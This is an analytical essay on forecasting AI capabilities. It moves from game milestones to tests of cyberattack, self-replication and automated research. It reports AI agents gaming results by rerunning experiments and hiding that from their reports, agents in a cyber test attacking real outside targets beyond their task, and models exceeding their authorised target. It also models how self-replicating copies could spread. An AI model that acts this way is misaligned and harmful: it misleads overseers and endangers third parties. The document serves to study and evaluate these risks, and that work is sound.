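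The later surveys were larger: AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses, and the 2023 survey received 2,778, with about 250 estimates per task. Both repeated the 2016 milestones with small edits, including any that the researchers thought AI had already reached. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. By 2023, the median expected wait for every game task was ten years or less.

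### Forecasts about Minecraft, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

Few forecasts with a recorded date exist for the games in this record. In January 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on when an AI system would learn Montezuma's Revenge in under half an hour. Go-Explore had already far outscored people at the game, so the question was about learning speed. Thirty minutes of play is about 108,000 frames, and the agents trained with random network distillation had used roughly 18,000 times as many.

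An early snapshot of the question shows 59 forecasters and a median of June 2025. By May 2025, Metaculus had 61 forecasters and the median had moved later, to 29 January 2026. A quarter of the combined probability still fell before 3 March 2025, which had already passed, so some participants had probably not updated their forecasts.

The closest thing to an advance forecast for Minecraft is a prediction market. In one snapshot of Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2027?*, traders put the chance at 12%. RSG stands for "random seed glitchless", meaning a new random world and no exploiting of bugs. The Gemini team took 27 hours to kill the dragon, about 160 times the market's limit, so that result is almost no evidence about whether 12% was a good estimate.

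Traders in a version of the market with a later deadline disagreed about what counted as AI. According to the discussion on Manifold, the rules allowed a bot with hard-coded steps, but one trader objected that the market's description used the term "AI", not "any computer program". Another trader recalled such a bot, which could see blocks hidden from a normal player and had apparently finished the game in about three hours after many attempts. Depending on who was judging, a forecast that "AI will beat Minecraft" could therefore have come true years before a language model beat the game.

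Other remarks about AI's progress gave no timeline. In 2022 Linxi Fan and colleagues introduced MineDojo, a large set of Minecraft tasks with a collection of videos, wiki pages and forum posts for agents to learn from. They called defeating the Ender Dragon a moonshot goal, so they thought it was very hard, but they could have expected it to take four years or twenty. Likewise, Scientific American's *AI Takes on Popular Minecraft Game in Machine-Learning Contest* described AI as "nowhere close" to a child who can learn to find a diamond from a ten-minute video. This was a fair description of AI at the time, but it didn't predict when AI would catch up.

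There seem to be even fewer advance forecasts for NetHack. In January 2026, Kenny thought a win would need a carefully designed interface, but this view was about method and also had no date.

Few people recorded probabilities in advance, so claims that the game successes surprised people are hard to check. A dragon kill in October 2026 would not greatly surprise someone who had given it a 40% chance by then, but it would be a serious forecasting failure for someone who had given it 1%. We can't tell which kind of forecaster was more common. Asking people afterward what they had expected is a poor substitute, because by then they know the result.

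### The cost of waiting for feedback

Some forecasters used a model of training costs instead of asking for dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used estimates of the human brain's computing power to forecast when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. One of its most important inputs was the effective horizon: how much experience an AI system needs, on average, to tell whether a change to its behaviour made things better or worse. In simplified form, the training cost is

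$$C = F \times H \times N.$$

Here $F$ is the computation needed for each second of experience, $H$ is the effective horizon in seconds, and $N$ is the number of samples the system must learn from, each $H$ seconds long. If $F$ and $N$ stay the same, training an AI system takes a thousand times as much computation when feedback takes a thousand times as long to arrive.

In Minecraft, an agent that imitates recorded play gets feedback on every action, or every 0.05 seconds, while an agent rewarded only at the end of a ten-minute attempt waits 600 seconds for feedback. The table assumes that $F$ and $N$ are the same in every row.

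| When feedback arrives | Horizon | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 0.05 seconds | 1 |
| After a ten-minute attempt | 600 seconds | 12,000 |
| After a 27-hour game | 97,200 seconds | 1.9 million |
| After a year-long project | 32 million seconds | 630 million |

If the computing power developers could afford doubled every year, getting from the first row to the last would take about 29 years. The choice of horizon can therefore affect the forecast more than almost anything else in the model.

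Language models seem to be evidence against the longer horizons. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Much of Gemini 4 Argon's knowledge of Minecraft came from this training, and four copies of it then worked towards one goal for 27 hours. A forecast that assumed a 27-hour task requires 27 hours of experience per training signal would have greatly overestimated the compute needed for training.

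Cotra's model can be defended because it allowed for success through short-horizon training. It spread the probability over training horizons from about a second to many years, with real weight on the short ones, and did not require the horizon to equal the length of the task. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because short-horizon training had come to look more plausible.

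Pretraining on text also lets a model learn from other people's long experience. Minecraft players spent years finding out how to beat the dragon and wrote down how to do it, and a model can learn this from their text one token at a time. In a new line of research, where nobody has written down the answer, an AI system might still need slow feedback of its own. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning after pretraining, and some of that training may involve long tasks. If so, the final model has learned from more delayed feedback than the short horizon of pretraining suggests.

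The defence based on written knowledge has weakened since GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But those games are small and respond to each move at once, so they don't test what happens when feedback takes months. On balance, the game record is good evidence for short horizons on well-documented tasks, but it barely tests how hard it is to learn from slow feedback.

### Forecasts about AI progress in general

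There are too few forecasts about games to show whether people usually underestimate AI progress in them, but there is more evidence on AI progress as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

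Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether that would last and often chose figures halfway between the faster and older trends. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

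The largest error was in mathematics. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. According to Todd, a survey in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years. But by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast looks far too late even if a strict judge decides that people helped too much. No forecast for a game milestone in the 2016 survey was off by nearly as much.

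For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026, how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, close to both median forecasts.

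The experts' answer was close to what the long-run trend implied. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every 216 days, and Kwa and colleagues had found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The faster trend that METR measured for models released since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six. Much of the disagreement therefore came from which period of past data each forecaster extended.

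Some forecasters did not underestimate AI. Todd's forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies may turn out too high, and Todd was right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd estimates 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the scenario less favourably than Todd did, although it came from their own organisation.

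These scorings also provide less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests, because a single speed-up in AI progress could have made forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons all too low. Levermore's grading, which covers an earlier period, found no such bias. Forecasters who now add a fixed correction for underestimating AI are assuming that the recent speed-up will continue.

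### Whether, when and how

A median date can hide doubt about whether something will happen at all. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 45% chance of succeeding at a task within five years and thinks that otherwise it never will. That forecaster has no median date, because the total chance is below 50%. Another forecaster is certain that AI will succeed in about 30 years and not before, so has a clear median. A survey that reports only medians would make the second forecaster look more confident in AI.

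The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast separately whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and when. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

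The wording matters here too, because the question is about what panelists will agree on. Someone might be sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 and still doubt that a panel would agree on it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report that had presented answers to this kind of question as ordinary probabilities.

Nearly all of the game forecasts predicted when AI would succeed, so few were wrong about whether it would. The Atari forecast put success about five years too late, while the Angry Birds forecast probably put it too early, at least for a public demonstration.

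Forecasters made a different kind of mistake when they built a method into the question. The 2016 survey included several milestones for agents that would learn from the screen without knowing anything about the game. The Gemini agents knew a lot about Minecraft and never saw the screen. A forecaster who had watched only for progress in learning from pixels would have had little warning of the dragon kill, since that skill still lags. Fan and colleagues came closer on method than most. In 2022 they called killing the dragon a moonshot, but they also bet that agents would need to learn from what people had put on the internet about the game.

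## Tests of dangerous autonomous capabilities

Companies, governments and nonprofits also test AI systems directly for dangerous long-horizon capabilities, so forecasters don't have to rely on games alone. Some tests measure whether a system can carry out a multi-step cyberattack, working from a foothold in a network to its most protected data. Others measure autonomous replication and adaptation, METR's term in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) for a system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the wild. Researchers also test whether AI can automate AI research by choosing ideas, running experiments and judging the results without human help.

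AI developers use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold in their safety frameworks and so needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the GPT-5.6 models "High" in cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later with a cybersecurity rating of "Critical", the next level up. Thresholds are most useful if tests can show that a model is approaching one.

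### A 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for AI agents to attack. Its range "The Last Ones" is the closest parallel to the diamond chain. The agent begins with access to a network of about 20 machines in four sections and must complete 32 steps that end with taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

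*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the testers group the steps into nine milestones and score partial progress. These milestones only measure how far an agent got, whereas those in the diamond task gave agents a reward to learn from.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Counting only finished attacks would have shown no progress before April, even though Opus 4.6, released in February, was already getting halfway on average.

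The averages also give a rough idea of how close a model was to finishing. Suppose a run survives each step with the same probability $p$ and stops for good at its first failure. The expected number of completed steps is then

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32}.$$

An average of 16 steps implies a success rate per step of $p \approx 95.3\%$, at which about 22% of runs would finish. An average of 22 implies $p \approx 97.6\%$, at which about 46% would finish. Raising $p$ by just over two percentage points would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

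Both models finished less often than this simple model predicts. The shortfall could be due to a few unusually hard steps late in the chain or to chance, since each model had only ten runs. Mythos Preview's three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than a typical run by Opus 4.6.

Results changed quickly after that. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure the AI Security Institute (AISI) later gave as 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI points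 out that the improvement came from a later version of the same model, so a forecaster who tracks only new model names could miss a large change.

More computing power during the attack also helped. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, but V4-Pro didn't get as far as several older, more expensive models.

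The simulated network was much easier to attack than a well-defended one. Nobody monitored it for intruders, it lacked common defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The agent could therefore keep making mistakes over 100 million tokens, much as the Gemini team was free to die 605 times. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against good defences.

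### Single skills and whole attacks

AISI also gives models shorter tasks that test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

Using these shorter tasks, AISI estimates cyber time horizons much as METR does for software. For example, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both trends.

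AISI can't tell whether those two models started a faster trend, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI keeps the token limit low so that models still fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models but understate what they can do with more tokens.

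Perfect scores on those six tasks did not lead to perfect scores on the ranges. The first version of Mythos Preview failed 7 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones, even with 40 times as many tokens. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, showed the same gap. It matched Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks, but on The Last Ones it kept pace only up to step 11, then stalled and got no further than the older Opus 4.5.

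AISI notes two possible explanations for this pattern. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill the next step required, or it may have been unable to sustain a plan for that long. The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the model lacks one skill, training on that skill could quickly take it much further, whereas poor long-range planning would probably hold it back on other long tasks too.

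### A better-defended network

After models completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed a harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it.

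| Model | Range | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

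GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their guesses about the network. AISI had not seen this behavior on its ranges before.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker as evidence because it leaves out any runs that didn't finish. The conditions also favoured the models, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions have and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model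 can do in a hardened network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence of what it can do in one with a security team.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had a success rate of zero on the Zero Energy range, while the next generation of OpenAI models reached 100%. A forecaster who had only the first score would have had no warning of this jump. But GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, an easier range, according to The Decoder. That partial progress was a better sign of what was coming than the zero on Zero Energy.

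AISI's staff had not expected the jump. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Nobody seems to have published a date or probability for the jump, so we can't measure how wrong that expectation was.

Other tests show a large but less sudden improvement. The security company Irregular uses a suite called FrontierCyber to test whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

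| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The difficulty labels are therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do, at least below the top level. The zero scores at the top level don't show how close GPT-6 Astra came to solving those challenges.

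Open models, whose weights people can download, matter here because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and it thinks this gap has broadly held. If it continues to hold, forecasters can use closed models' results to anticipate what open models will soon be able to do.

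### Copying itself to new machines

Tests of self-replication are less advanced, and most cover only parts of the task. In 2023 METR built four simple agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks that an AI system might need to do to keep running on its own. One was to write a new language model agent, and another was to make an agent restart automatically whenever its machine rebooted. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks. These results are now dated, but METR's definition of self-replication is still in use.

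*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that some AI systems had copied themselves without human help. METR's definition of the self-replication threat also requires a system to acquire resources and adapt to whatever it encounters. According to the paper, Anthropic gives more weight to whether a system can exploit security flaws, deceive people and survive on its own if nobody intervenes to stop it. A forecast that "AI will self-replicate" could therefore have come true in 2025 by one definition and remain unresolved by another, much like the forecast that AI would beat Minecraft.

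The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to measure the component skills of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power independently. The institute tested five leading models in the third quarter of 2025 and found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. The results did not establish whether a model could use them on the open internet, where companies check who is renting their machines and may shut down a suspicious account.

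Scores on separate components can mislead in either direction. Suppose a system must get money, rent a machine, copy itself there and keep running, and succeeds at each of these 80% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, it completes all four only 41% of the time. But a population of copies doesn't need each attempt to work. If every copy makes $m$ attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt produces a working copy with probability $q$, the population tends to grow when

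$$mq > 1.$$

With 20 attempts per copy, any success rate above 5% would be enough to average more than one success per copy. Whether a system could make that many attempts depends on how much they cost and how quickly people notice them, which a test of component skills doesn't measure.

The RepliBench results are also old for this field, since the models that solved Zero Energy came out about a year later. Breaking into a network is one way to obtain computing power, so at least that component of the test has probably become easier for the newest models. A complete test would still have to check whether a system can keep itself running afterwards.

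The AI Security Institute's broader autonomy tests, which include simplified versions of self-replication and AI research, support the view that the underlying skills are improving quickly. The institute reports that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Many harmless jobs also require these general skills, so the increase is only indirect evidence about replication.

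### Research questions without a known answer

A network attack has a clear test of success, which is whether the agent gets the data, but research often has no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They then asked some of the researchers who wrote those papers, as the people best placed to judge, to grade the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

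Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for GPUs. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the dense writing, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. But they found a few minor results interesting and noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own.

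The agents were much better at engineering than at research. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the agent software, which the researchers fixed. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day, for a total of six days, and asked for a more readable draft.

The agents lacked judgement about when to persist and when to start again. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small experiments that couldn't have been conclusive. Neither fundamentally changed direction after that, and they finished with more than half their model budget unused.

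The agents could also request reviews from other AI systems, which identified many of the faults the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the work. Unlike a Minecraft player, who can see from dying that a plan has failed, a research agent can go on improving a paper whose basic idea is wrong.

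Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could eventually provide the reward signal that open-ended research lacks. If the reviewers' verdicts were reliable, developers could use them to train agents with RL. The experiment can't show that they are reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all of the same failures occurred.

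Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors to predict the results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. If that chance applied independently to each paper, both would fail 49% of the time, so the rejections are almost no evidence against the forecast. The coauthors were less accurate about why the agents would fail. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen. Forecasters who correctly predict that AI will fail at a task can still misjudge how long it will keep failing if they are wrong about the cause.

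### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining, a research task with a numerical result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access during the test. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither tested model had seen the paper describing that method.

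On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of ten runs averages about $1.5\sigma$ above the true mean. An agent that reports only the best run can therefore claim progress where there is none. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out altogether.

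Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score rather than answer a question. But the two studies used mostly different models and instructions, so the score may not be the cause.

Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several poor results. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the published score. Implementing the method was therefore an obstacle, as well as coming up with it.

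This complicates the conclusion that agents can already do the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run any experiment they chose, but Epoch AI's agents had to make one particular method work as well as its inventors had. Epoch AI's task leaves less room for error, because a small mistake in a training method may lower the score without causing a visible fault.

A third test had a similar outcome. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine learning research challenges. The agents had 12 hours and powerful GPUs, and they had to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

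AI companies describe their own use of AI more favourably. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Companies benefit from such claims, but they also see far more of this work than outsiders do.

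The two pictures are compatible. A model can save researchers weeks on work with a clear measure of success and still be unable to take a new question to a publishable answer. The few decisions that people still make may also be the most important ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that limited computing power or the need for real-world data could slow AI progress even if agents acquire the missing judgement. Planned regular repeats of the test should show how fast the gap is closing.

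### Incidents outside the simulations

Several incidents in 2026 involved real systems. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI did this. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs they used it to act against outside targets.

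The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and beginning to monitor tests as they ran (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Testing on a sealed network is safer, but testers learn less about what an agent would do on the open internet.

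In this incident, the agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned. Success rates on a range don't capture this behavior, because they measure what a model can do when its operators tell it to attack.

After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a model can pass a test based on one known incident and still overstep in situations the test doesn't cover.

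## What carries over from games to dangerous capabilities

No AI model finished The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, until April 2026. By May, two models had. The diamond task and NetHack went much the same way, with years of failure and then several successes close together. People who expect other dangerous capabilities to arrive like this are relying, often without spelling it out, on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

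1. Dangerous tasks, like long games, are chains of dependent steps.
2. Agents finished the games once they had useful prior knowledge, feedback and a workable interface.
3. Dangerous tasks offer these things too.
4. So we should expect a long period of failure on dangerous tasks, followed by quick success.

The argument works well for cyberattack, less well for self-replication and worst for AI research.

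### Chains outside games

A network attack is clearly a chain of steps, since an attacker must reach a machine before taking data from it. Self-replication is one too, because a system needs a second machine before it can copy itself there. Research fits this pattern less well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed nearly every technical step, but reviewers rejected their papers because the agents had chosen poor experiments.

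Even in a cyber attack, some steps take an expert much longer than others. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps covered only about 6 of the 14 hours the researchers estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. (AISI later raised that estimate to 20 hours.) A full attack therefore looked further away when progress was measured in hours rather than steps, but a model completed one in April.

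A model's chance of completing a step can also depend on the rest of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued. A second small model had a larger gap of about 31 percentage points on problems twice as long. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain much of the effect.

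The effect may be smaller in the best current models, and cyberattacks differ from the arithmetic in the experiment. But the experiment gives one reason why models with perfect scores on AISI's longest single-skill tasks still failed on its cyber ranges. Multiplying success rates from short exercises can make a long task look easier than it is.

### Why the ingredients don't give a date

No single ingredient was necessary or sufficient in the games, so the second premise holds only loosely. In 2024, someone could also have used the ingredients to predict that a model would eventually win NetHack, but they would have learned little about when. The language models that played it that year received the game's state as text, saw the result of every move, and had probably read a great deal about the game. Even with all three ingredients, they made almost no progress, and the first known win came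 nearly two years later.

The record doesn't strongly support the claim that researchers choose games they expect to solve, which would make success look inevitable. Entries to the diamond contests failed under the organisers' rules for three years, and AISI designed Zero Energy to be difficult for the models that later solved it. Publicity is a bigger problem, because people hear more about the games that AI has finished than about those it hasn't. Researchers also prefer tasks that a program can score, which matters a great deal for forecasts about research.

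### Code is already the interface

The Gemini team beat Minecraft by writing programs that used a library to get the position of every nearby object. Nobody has such a library for robots, which limits what the result implies about them.

The same objection has little force for cyberattacks or AI research, since people already do most of this work by typing commands and writing code. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the Zero Energy test, in which the models started on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login credentials for it. Nobody had to convert the task into a form that suited a language model. The need for that conversion was one of the barriers that held back game-playing agents for years.

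Self-replication is a mixed case. Copying files to another machine takes a few commands, but renting the machine may involve payments and identity checks that companies designed for people.

### Crimes with few demonstrations

Agents that depend on imitation should find some dangerous tasks harder than Minecraft because there are fewer examples to imitate. Minecraft players have published thousands of hours of video, but criminals rarely publish complete records of their successful attacks, and there are few records, if any, of an AI system staying online for months while people try to shut it down.

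However, a model can learn most parts of an attack without seeing a complete one. Security testers and system administrators write openly about their work, which overlaps with much of what an attacker does. On Zero Energy, the models received only an objective, and Zorz reports that they devised new techniques when they got stuck. Scarce demonstrations are more likely to matter for the parts of a crime that have little public record, such as staying undetected for a long time.

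The table applies the main ingredients from the games to each capability.

| Ingredient | Multi-step cyberattack | Self-replication | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Plenty on each skill, little on whole crimes | Plenty on running servers, little on surviving opposition | Many papers and much code, little on abandoned ideas |
| Feedback | Fast and clear at most steps | Fast for copying, slow for survival | Fast for training scores, slow for choosing a question |
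| Interface | Commands and code | Commands and code, plus checks meant for people | Commands and code |
| Simulated practice | Simulated networks | Easy for copying, hard for people's reactions | Small experiments in place of large ones |
| Retries | Free in tests, limited by defenders in practice | Many copies can try until someone stops them | Allowed, but each one uses computing power |
| Best evidence so far | Complete attacks on a hardened network that nobody was watching | Component skills in simplified settings | Strong engineering, rejected papers |

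### Alarms and second chances

The Gemini players could die and carry on, but a real attacker who makes a mistake may set off an alarm and lose access for good.

Suppose each try at a step works with probability $p$, and each failed try has probability $d$ of getting the agent caught, which ends the attack. If the agent can otherwise keep trying, it gets through the step with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

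For an attack of 12 steps with $p = 0.8$, the results are:

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing all 12 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 7% |

An agent that nobody is watching always succeeds in the end, but the same agent succeeds only 7% of the time if it loses access after any mistake. Tests on unwatched networks can therefore make a fairly error-prone agent look unstoppable. Defenders have less effect on an agent that seldom fails. An agent with $p = 0.975$ would complete 74% of attacks even if it lost access after any mistake.

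Zero Energy is close to the top row of the table, because it had automatic protection but no defenders. Zorz notes that AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Some of these differences could make real companies easier to attack, since users make mistakes and old systems may have known flaws. AISI has said it is developing tests with active defences, which would help show how much the missing defenders matter.

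Games also provide some evidence about irreversible errors. GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a server where it couldn't undo anything, although it had two earlier games to learn from. Attackers who fail against one company can move on to another, which is a kind of retry that no single company can prevent.

### Work that no program can score

The strongest objection to applying the game record to AI research is that research often lacks the quick, clear test of success that games and network attacks have.

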